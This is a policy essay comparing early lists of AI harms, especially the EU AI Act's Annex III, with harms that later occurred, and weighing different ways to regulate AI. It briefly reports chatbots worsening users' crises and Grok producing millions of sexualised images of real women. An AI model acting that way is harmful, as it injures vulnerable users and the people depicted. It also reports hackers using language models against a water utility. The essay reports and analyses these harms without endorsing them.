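A cell reads "known" if the harm was already on record and the list covered it at least partly. A harm that a list left out counts as a miss, even if it was outside what the list's writers were asked to cover. The EU guidelines column includes the longer draft of December 2018. The last column combines OpenAI's 2019 warnings with two papers from 2021.

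| Harm | Malicious-use report, 2018 | Poll of Americans, 2018 | EU guidelines, 2018–19 | Crime workshop, 2019 | Parliament's list, 2020 | AI Act proposal, 2021 | Language-model papers, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimants wrongly flagged | Miss | Miss | Partial | Miss | Known | Known | Miss |
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition | Miss | Partial | Partial | Miss | Miss | Known | Miss |
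| Dismissal by software | Miss | Partial | Miss | Miss | Partial | Hit | Miss |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Miss | Known | Miss | Miss | Known | Known | Miss |
| Sexual deepfakes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| AI propaganda and election fakes | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Partial | Partial | Hit |
| Fraud by impersonation | Hit | Miss | Partial | Hit | Miss | Known | Hit |
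| Hacking carried out by AI | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss | Partial |
| Chatbots and users in crisis | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Invented court cases | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Partial | Hit |
| Rushed approval of military targets | Miss | Partial | Partial | Miss | Partial | Miss | Miss |
| Test models breaking into real systems | Miss | Partial | Partial | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |

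Of the 84 cells, 49 are misses and 13 are full hits. The language-model papers have four of the full hits, the malicious-use report and the crime workshop have three each, the poll has two, and the AI Act proposal has one. The Parliament's list and the EU guidelines have none.

Also counting partial hits and already known harms changes the order. The proposal and the poll then lead with seven of the twelve harms each, but four of the proposal's seven were already known. Much of the poll's score comes from short, broad items such as "surveillance".

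These totals depend on the choice of rows. Splitting impersonation fraud into cloned voices and tailored emails, for instance, would give three lists another hit. The language-model column also has an advantage because it pools several papers, the most detailed of which appeared eight months after the proposal.

Six of the twelve harms were fully predicted by at least one list. But seven lists missed sexual deepfakes, which were already harming women before any of the lists appeared.

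### Four explanations for the misses

One explanation is that the legal lists focused on institutions judging people, such as a welfare office scoring claimants or an employer dismissing staff. The Parliament and the Commission have one miss in six cells for the three harms of this type at the top of the table. They have no hits and five misses in eight cells for the four harms that people inflict on each other with AI tools (sexual deepfakes, propaganda, fraud and hacking).

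The form of the entries made this more likely. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), an Annex III use case describes a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer and the person subject to the system. That description fits a police force using AI on a suspect much better than a teenager using it on a classmate.

The malicious-use report and the crime workshop had the opposite fault. Together they have hits in six of eight cells on harms between people but misses in all six cells on decisions by institutions, because they considered only what criminals, terrorists or hostile states might do. Neither a focus on institutions' decisions nor a focus on attackers leads to the lonely chatbot user, whom nobody is judging or attacking. The language-model researchers thought of this user because they were studying conversations.

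A second possible explanation is that the AI Act relies on intended purpose, which, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, depends on what the provider writes in its own documents. This is an obstacle for general tools such as chatbots. Apart from the Parliament's list, which also sorted AI by use, the other lists avoided this problem because they described what people might do with the technology.

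Relying on intended purpose made gaps in the lists harder to close later more than it created them. It cannot have caused the worst miss, because nudify apps advertised what they were for. A different test would not have been enough for chatbots either, because Annex III had no entry on companionship.

Poor risk assessment can also weaken the lists' existing entries, because providers may exempt some listed systems themselves. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, users and experts, and found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess its risks systematically.

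The Commission also left problems to other laws, which is why it did not address military systems and dealt only weakly with elections. It still does this. When one government suggested banning AI made for writing malware, the Commission replied in 2026 that cybersecurity legislation and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems seemed to cover the risk. On political disinformation, it pointed to the Digital Services Act and a 2024 regulation on political advertising, but the regulation hardly applies to forged recordings that people share without being paid.

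That reason for omission did not apply to the lists without legal force, and the EU guidelines and the poll both included autonomous weapons. The Parliament named both weapons and elections, even though it was asking for a law.

The last explanation is that the drafters relied on already reported harms. This fits the proposal's four known harms and its omission of AI-run hacking, which had no documented case in April 2021. The malicious-use report predicted such attacks before any had occurred. The language-model researchers also included harms that nobody had reported yet, labelling several of their risks "anticipated".

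Sexual deepfakes count against this explanation, since a method that followed the evidence would have included them. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the Commission disregarded evidence from its own consultations on several important points. Their main example is the choice between one general law and separate laws for each sector, so their criticism doesn't directly concern the entries in Annex III.

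The proposal's drafters relied on reports of harm, but used them selectively. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues warned that AI-driven recommendation systems and misinformation campaigns could "trigger addiction and opinion manipulation". The proposal contained no entry on addictive design, and five years later the Commission was still only monitoring it.

None of the four explanations accounts for all seven misses on sexual deepfakes. The malicious-use report discussed fake videos of politicians, workshop participants worried about phone calls from fake relatives, and the Commission wanted fakes to be labeled. All three were concerned that someone would believe the fake. This focus on deception may have led them to overlook the harm to women depicted in sexual deepfakes.

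### What developers and researchers named

The lists were written by small groups, but a larger comparison suggests that their gaps were not accidents of who took part. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks named in the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face with 967 risks that researchers had described in 43 earlier frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The study used a language model to help sort the material into seven categories.

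| Category | Named by developers | Named by researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
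| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The 40% is what remains after subtracting the researchers' other shares. Malicious use and misinformation make up 35% of the incidents but 14% of the risks developers named and 23% of those researchers named. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents.

Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups neglected these harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. But the crime workshop ranked impersonation first in 2019, so people who had been asked to think like criminals could predict that behaviour well enough. Developers documenting a model start from its technical faults, so bias and errors naturally dominate their documentation.

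The developers' figures are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Of 64,116 documents with a section on risk, about 85% had nothing substantial in it, and most of those sections were the standard template, left blank. Many of the remaining documents were copies of one another, and the comparison counts every copy, so a single widely copied text can shift the percentages.

The table is also not a ranking of who was right. Overreliance received 7% of researchers' attention and made up 2% of incidents, but this gap is weak evidence of a false alarm. The incident data stop in January 2025, before most of the lawsuits over chatbots, and the databases barely record this kind of harm. For malicious use, the shares are fairly close, at 17% of researchers' attention and 22% of incidents.

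Companies' reports to investors have a different bias. *Whose Risks Count?* found that filings had named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or to democracy. Companies lose money when their products fail, but harms to society fall on everyone else. Investor filings therefore can't fill the gaps in legislators' lists.

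### Fears with little harm to show for them

Several feared uses have left almost no trace of harm. Most of these apparent false alarms have one of three possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Feared use | Feared by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone has used it | Burglar robots, privately owned driverless cars as weapons | Crime workshop |
| | Lie detectors at borders | AI Act proposal |
| Warnings or laws may have deterred it | Citizen scoring in Europe | EU guidelines, AI Act proposal |
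| Its harm would probably go unseen | AI safety components in infrastructure, dispatch of emergency services | AI Act proposal |
| | Fully autonomous weapons | EU guidelines, Parliament, poll |
| None of these | Service robots carrying bombs | Malicious-use report |

The last row describes the clearest false alarm, because suitable robots are common and an explosion would make the news. Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, since even China, which had few laws to prevent one, did not adopt a national AI score.

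### Power, water and traffic

In the final wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers only AI used as a "safety component", such as software that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. No well-documented case of such a component injuring people has come to light, and infrastructure is not among the areas where the Commission found most of its Annex III incidents in 2026.

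AI has threatened infrastructure in other ways:

- Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. They broke into its office computers and tried to reach the systems that control its equipment, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026).
- In August 2026, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens industrial controllers in the energy, water and manufacturing sectors, as the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) records.
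- The sharp swings in the amount of power that AI systems draw have damaged batteries, generators and cooling units in data centres, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026).

All three match the lists only partly at best, because the harm fell in a listed area but no AI safety component failed. In Monterrey the danger came from the attackers' AI, and a utility that ran no AI would have been just as exposed. The worst fears are also still only warnings. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thought a major incident could happen that year or the next.

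The lack of reported AI component failures may still reflect poor records. Control Global's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity incident reporting is not working* counts more than 1,500 incidents involving control systems in the electricity sector, very few of which operators identified as computer-related. The count comes from one trade publication and does not concern AI. But if engineers often fail to trace faults to a computer, they will also miss those caused by an AI component inside it.

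Official bodies are also still working out what to look for. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that AI could make water, power and food systems more vulnerable. Its report, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), found the government's instructions for assessing this risk inadequate. In the EU, some respondents to the 2025 consultation wanted the entry to cover any AI that keeps infrastructure running, and the Commission decided to monitor the area.

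### Lie detectors at the border

The proposal listed polygraphs and similar tools for border officials. One European example was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. Researchers tested it at the borders of Greece, Hungary and Latvia. According to The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021), the trial cost €4.5 million and ended in 2019.

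A journalist from The Intercept tried iBorderCtrl that year and answered honestly. The system flagged four of the 16 answers as false. This was only one person's test, but it resembles the failure that critics expected, since there is no reliable facial sign of lying. The project worked with volunteers, and no official is known to have turned a traveller away because of it.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency in March 2019 to obtain the project's ethical and legal assessments. By his account in *iBorderCtrl*, the court ruled in December 2021 that the public could see passages about such technology in general, but that other information could be withheld to protect commercial interests. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that the court seemed to want public oversight to begin only after a pilot project had ended. Breyer appealed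 and lost, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*.

The entry therefore shouldn't count as a false alarm. Border forces never adopted iBorderCtrl widely, the public criticism and the lawsuit may have discouraged others, and much of the evidence on how well it worked stayed secret. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* quotes Petra Molnar, a lawyer who specialises in migration technology, on the "very real harms" of such experiments, but the public record doesn't show how many travellers iBorderCtrl misjudged.

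Speech recognition software used to detect cheating in English tests did far more damage in migration than the lie detector did. British officials reportedly deported up to 7,000 people wrongly after the software flagged them. The Commission knew of this case before it wrote the proposal. The lie detector was a more futuristic worry than the broader entry on AI in migration, which had this documented harm behind it.

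### Counting people instead of incidents

Every score so far gives each incident the same weight, so the Dutch benefits scandal counts as much as one faked photograph. Even a careful count, *Whose Risks Count?*, does this. It merged records from three databases into 9,001 incidents, treating a continuing episode and any later lawsuits and investigations as one incident. It recorded whether each incident harmed an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but not how many people it harmed.

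A small recount shows how much this matters. It uses a cautious figure of 20,000 victims for the Dutch benefits scandal, roughly the number who had come forward by mid-2021 minus those the government compensated by mistake. It compares these with 300 separate reports of sexual deepfakes, roughly the number of sexualisation incidents in a study of children and AI. The last column shows how much of the combined total the AI Act proposal covered, given that it listed welfare scoring but not sexual deepfakes.

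| Way of counting | Welfare scandal | Sexual deepfakes | Covered by the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| People, one per deepfake report | 20,000 | 300 | 99% |
| People, adding the victims of one Telegram bot | 20,000 | 100,300 | 17% |

When people are counted instead of reports, the welfare scandal goes from a tiny share of the harm to nearly all of it. The third row reverses the order again. A database could record the 2020 Telegram bot as one incident, although it had more than 100,000 victims. Assuming one victim per report is therefore as misleading for deepfakes as for welfare, and the result depends on whether anyone has counted the victims behind each report. Nobody has counted them for Grok, which produced millions of sexualised images showing an unknown number of real women.

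Ranking the harms by severity would change the order again, though there is no common scale for them. Many Dutch parents lost their savings or their homes. Some of the women in the Telegram pictures may never have learned that the pictures existed, while others may have suffered for years.

Counting people harmed instead of incidents also changes how the lists compare. The crime workshop and the malicious-use report do well when incidents are counted, because fraud and fakes make up much of the databases. Counting people favours the Parliament's and the Commission's lists where a public authority has wronged thousands at once, although the harm in the Dutch case was already known. Including the victims of the Telegram bot lowers the coverage of all seven lists, because none of them named sexual images.

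## Lists, tests, model rules and bans: which kinds of rule kept up

Companion chatbots and nudify apps fell outside nearly every early list, so they are useful for comparing how different kinds of rule apply to products that nobody had planned for. The table shows how four kinds of rule would treat two hypothetical products from small companies, a chatbot sold as a friend for lonely people and an app that makes fake nude images of anyone in a photograph.

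| Design | Example | Companion chatbot | Nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list with an update clause | Annex III of the AI Act | Not listed, and the Commission cannot add it | Not listed, and the Commission cannot add it |
| Test of impact | Canada's directive and a US bill, both 2019 | At most a privacy check | At most a privacy check |
| Duties on general-purpose models | AI Act, since August 2025 | Indirect, through the maker of the underlying model | Almost no effect |
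| Ban tied to a foreseeable outcome | AI Act, since December 2026 | No such ban | Banned |

### A closed list with an update clause

The EU's legislators expected Annex III to need changes. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the list without a new law if they belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. An addition takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six.

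Article 7 sets out 11 criteria for judging the risk, and companion chatbots meet several of them. Their users may be vulnerable because of their age. Documented allegations count as evidence, which would include the lawsuits over users' deaths, and the Commission may not treat damage to health as easy to reverse. Other criteria weigh against a high-risk classification, since users can stop at any time and the Commission has to consider the benefits some of them report. The Commission could reasonably decide either way, but it doesn't get to apply the criteria because none of the eight areas includes companionship.

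Comparing risks would be hard even within the eight areas. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating risk, in its 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines. Without one, nobody can show that software for screening tenants is as dangerous as software for marking exams.

The nudify app has the same problem with areas, and the duties for high-risk systems also suit it poorly. Those duties concern matters such as data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, which make sense for a product with a legitimate use. A nudify app would do just as much harm if it kept good records and produced accurate pictures.

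Changing the areas takes much longer. The yearly check does not include them, and under *Article 112* the European Commission must review them by August 2028 and every four years after that. It can propose a new area sooner, but the Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law to add it.

It is unclear whether the Commission can use its power to add uses yet. Article 7 belongs to a part of the Act that legislators postponed in July 2026, and an online edition of the amended text gives its starting date as 2 December 2027. However, another article granted the Commission the power from August 2024, and in its 2026 review the Commission described itself as having it. This has had no practical effect so far, because the Commission has not tried to add any uses.

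### A test of impact

Canada's rule for its own government scores each system instead of listing dangerous uses. The Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in April 2019, and departments had to follow it from April 2020. A department that wants software to make or support a decision about somebody answers a questionnaire, which produces a score from 0 to 100%. Each quarter of that scale is a level of impact.

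| Level | Expected effect on people | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions deducts 15% from its score. A system with a score of 55% then drops below 50% and moves from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is sensible, but the people who want the software also answer the questions. Departments must publish the results, which lets outsiders challenge them.

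Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the US Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. The bill would have extended impact assessments to companies with revenue above $50 million a year or personal data on more than a million people. These companies would have had to assess systems that posed a significant risk of unfair or biased decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission could have added criteria later. They could have kept the results secret. The bill never left committee, and neither did the revised versions its sponsors introduced in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

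Neither text would have done much about companion chatbots or nudify apps, because both texts were written for systems that make decisions about people, and these products don't. The American bill also required privacy assessments for systems that handle sensitive personal data, so a large companion company would have had to examine how it protected what users confided, but not whether its replies made suicidal users worse. Most makers of nudify apps were probably too small for the bill to apply.

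These gaps came from the scope of the two texts, and a broader law could use Canada's four levels for any product. Fake nudes can circulate forever, so a nudify app would probably belong at level IV. The companion chatbot is harder to place because most conversations have little lasting effect, which suggests level I, but a few users may die, which suggests level IV. Its level depends on whether the assessor considers the typical user or the worst case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues for giving priority to severity, which would put the chatbot near the top. A company assessing its own product would have a strong incentive to consider the typical user. The general criteria that the Commission rejected in 2021 had the same weakness.

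### Duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for models do not depend on a particular use, so a new kind of product cannot fall outside them merely because nobody anticipated it.

The strictest duties apply to the largest models, and most concern how a company manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment in the voluntary code, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Most of the report covers how to allocate the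 four responsibilities, because companies most need clarification on that.

If the maker of one of the largest models manages its risks well, that could help people who use companion chatbots built on it. The maker has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and might change how the model responds to people in distress. But the company that sells the chatbot doesn't have this duty, and it could switch to a smaller model whose maker doesn't have it either.

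The rules for general-purpose models barely affect nudify apps. Most image generators are trained with far less computing power than the threshold for the strictest duties. The duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as having a copyright policy, do not protect the people in the pictures.

xAI, which makes Grok, signed the safety chapter of the code in July 2025, and the duties began to apply in August. Five months later Grok posted millions of sexualised images in nine days. Sexual images are not among the four risks that the code requires signatories to assess. The episode shows that a company can promise to manage large-scale risks and still release a product that causes foreseeable harm to individuals. It does not show how companies behave under the threat of a fine, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

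Duties on models work better for hacking than a list of uses does. Annex III has no entry for hacking, but offensive hacking is one of the four named risks, and the makers of the largest models must assess it even if their customers never mention it. In 2023 the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued that regulators should focus on concrete high-risk uses, because assessing everything a versatile model might do would be a huge burden. Their objection is strong for most harms but weaker for hacking, because testers can measure the dangerous ability before release, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

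### A ban tied to a foreseeable outcome

The European Union's 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes covers nudify apps, as well as general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. It does not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate such images, and it does not apply to users who produce one by accident.

If any of the older bans cover companion chatbots, they are the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. These apply only when a system uses a manipulative technique or exploits a weakness, and significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. A chatbot that agrees with everything a depressed user says may not meet the legal definition of either manipulation or exploitation.

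Legislators could apply the newer test to companion chatbots. It would ban a chatbot if encouragement to self-harm was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company lacked reasonable safeguards. Regulators could check this with the kind of evaluation OpenAI already runs on difficult conversations about self-harm. They would have to decide what failure rate to accept and how vulnerable a user to assume.

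The test would be harder to apply to conversations than to pictures. An official can usually tell from a picture whether it shows a recognisable person naked, but a harmful conversation may contain no single reply to point to. Opponents would probably also argue that the rule could lead to a total ban for minors, the concern that led California's governor to veto a similar bill in 2025.

The ban was fairly quick by legislative standards, but it came more than seven years after the first nudify app and only after the Grok scandal. This kind of ban also has to name the outcome it prohibits, so it is no better than a list at dealing with harms nobody has named.

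### Do lists give certainty?

Supporters of lists argue that a company can tell whether the rules apply to it by checking whether its product is listed, and that most companies avoid the burden altogether. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defends the closed list mainly with the second argument. Only the listed uses count, so most AI systems in the eight areas remain free of the high-risk duties.

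appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested the claim of certainty. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, and several partner companies turned the draft rules into a series of questions. They then applied these to 106 systems for ordinary company departments, chosen at random from public sources. The table shows four of the ten departments and the total.

| Department | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total |
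|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| All ten departments | 19 | 42 | 44 | 106, including one possibly banned |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere between 18% and 58%, depending on the unclear cases. The Commission had expected 5 to 15%.

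The list worked well in some departments and badly in others. The researchers could sort nearly everything in human resources and marketing, because the list plainly includes recruitment and plainly doesn't include advertising shoes. In other departments, particular words were unclear. The researchers could not tell which national or European definition of critical infrastructure applied, whether software that recommends a job to a worker "allocates" it, or whether a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police.

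These doubts weaken the argument for certainty, but there are reasons to be cautious about the 40% figure. appliedAI wants companies to use more AI and had an interest in showing that the rules were confusing. It used drafts from 2021 and 2022 and looked only at internal business software. It also noted that, in its discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to be low-risk. Nor did it test general criteria, which would have required the same researchers to weigh severity and reversibility for all 106 systems, including the shoe adverts, and would probably have left a larger share unclear.

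Guidelines can resolve doubts about wording, but these came late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were due by 2 February 2026 and arrived in May. They were still a draft in late July. The part on Annex III alone runs to 147 pages, which suggests that the list provided little certainty by itself. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

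The draft does settle some questions. A company can't take its product off the list by having a person make the final decision. If several AI agents work together on a listed task, they count as one system, so a company can't split a recruitment tool into harmless-looking parts to avoid the list. The European Commission counts a chatbot that argues for an election candidate as high-risk, but not a program that drafts slogans for party staff to review. Software that only counts ballots is also outside the list, although ALLAI wanted it banned in 2021.

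If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise, and any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many companies openly advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research and public administration.

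A general assistant advertised for recruitment, among other things, would be high-risk under the rule. Its maker would have to manage foreseeable risks to users' health, which might also help a teenager in crisis. A chatbot sold only as a friend would not be high-risk, because it has no listed use to exclude. The rule would thus cover some of the products people use as companions, but only because their makers advertised them for other purposes, and those makers could avoid it by changing their advertising.

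appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would treat a system as high-risk to be safe, or avoid it. By contrast, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns that companies allowed to choose how risk is calculated may resort to "risk hacking" to get a lower classification. Both could be right, since buyers of software tend to fear breaching the rules, while sellers want to avoid the cost of compliance. Nobody can check yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have never applied.

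### Postponed before they applied

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The European Union's two main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and that the national authorities and inspection bodies were late too. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Legislators instead chose a fixed date, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready (Paul, Weiss, 2026).

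The delay was defensible because, without standards, companies would have spent money guessing how to comply, and some countries had no authority ready to check the results. But the institutions that asked companies to prepare had missed their own deadlines, and the people the software assesses bear the consequences of the delay.

The delay also exempts more products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so companies gained 16 more months to launch products that qualify for this exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agency that scores benefit claimants today with software it does not change could therefore wait until then, more than nine years after the Commission put such software on its list.

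Other laws give these people some protection in the meantime. The Hague District Court stopped SyRI in 2020 under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Uber drivers won in Amsterdam under data protection law. Neither law mentions high-risk AI, but both applied from the start to systems that no list had named. They are slower to use, because somebody has to discover the harm and go to court.

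### South Korea and Colorado

Two other governments passed laws that list sensitive uses. In December 2026, neither could yet fine companies for breaking the duties attached to its list.

| Law | Passed | Original start of duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | In force, with no fines for at least the first year |
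| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced by a narrower law due to start in January 2027 |

South Korea's law defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, criminal investigations, hiring, loans, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. A final, open-ended item lets the government add other areas by decree. The government could therefore add companion chatbots without a new law if it judged them dangerous enough, which the Commission cannot do. It had not done so in the law's first months.

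An open list still depends on how officials interpret it. When the law took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that a system would generally not count if a person made the final decision, and that highly automated vehicles were almost the only existing products that qualified. The EU's draft guidelines take the opposite view of human involvement. So Korea's list, though more flexible, may cover far fewer systems in practice.

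Colorado's law covered systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 while voicing reservations, and businesses lobbied against it. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge the outcome. Both versions concerned decisions about people, so neither covered companion chatbots or nudify apps.

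By contrast, the New York and California laws on companion chatbots took effect on time. They cover one product and impose a few specific duties, so fewer companies had a reason to oppose them and nobody had to wait for technical standards. Virginia's 2019 law on faked nude images was similarly narrow. The narrow laws kept up best with these harms, though all of them followed known cases. Legislators tend to act on cases that voters can easily picture, and a biased scoring system in a welfare office can run for years before it produces such a case.

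### How a list could keep up better

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but mainly for systems already classed as high-risk and for the largest models. If a companion app on a small model contributes to a death, nobody has to tell the authorities. The reports will therefore contain the least information about the uses legislators failed to anticipate. A wider duty to report deaths and serious injuries would give the yearly review better evidence than the press summaries the Commission used in 2026.

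The best objection to using reports is that they favour dramatic harms. A review based on reports alone would have missed tenant screening and debt collection, which respondents to the consultation raised, and this is a reason to keep the consultation as well. Reports would add most for chatbots, because the companies hold the conversations and outsiders see only the few cases that reach a court.

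Covering companion chatbots would require adding a new area to the list, and some scholars would drop fixed areas altogether. In 2024, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed judging the risk of concrete scenarios by the hazard, the people exposed, their vulnerability and the available responses. Their method could cover a lonely teenager using a chatbot, but someone would have to assess every scenario.

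Letting the Commission add areas would be simpler, but there is a serious constitutional argument against it. Under the EU's treaties, only the Parliament and the Council may decide the essential elements of a law, and the choice of which industries to regulate is arguably one of them. A modest change that avoids this problem would be for the Commission to review the areas every year, along with the uses, and propose a law when it finds a gap. It already has the right to do this, but nothing obliges it to before 2028.

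**Foreseeable misuse.** Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in 2023 that classification by intended purpose does not work for systems like ChatGPT, because users decide what to do with them. The draft guidelines illustrate the difficulty, since they define misuse as a use outside the intended purpose but base the purpose of a general system partly on which uses are foreseeable.

Almost any misuse of a general tool is foreseeable in some sense, so a company could face liability for whatever misuse its customers invent. The deepfake ban limits this risk by accepting reasonable safeguards, and a similar limit would make sense for other harms. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would have the most difficulty, because they can't correct misuse afterwards. Under the recitals, corrective measures are therefore judged in light of how a company distributes its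 system.

**Expiry dates.** The Commission may remove a use from Annex III only if it no longer poses significant risks and if removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The second condition is hard to meet, since removing duties nearly always removes some protection. Entries with little recorded harm, such as lie detectors at borders, could therefore stay on the list indefinitely. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, has long argued for sunset clauses in rules on technologies whose effects are uncertain. Under such a clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it, so somebody would have to justify each entry again.

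Expiry dates are the least convincing of these proposals, because a lack of recorded harm is poor evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Companies could also wait for a rule to lapse, and events in 2026 suggest that deadlines move in their favour. Canada uses a milder version for its directive, which stays in force but must be reviewed at fixed intervals. The government set the interval at six months in 2019 and lengthened it to two years in 2023, which suggests that even a willing one finds frequent revision hard to sustain.
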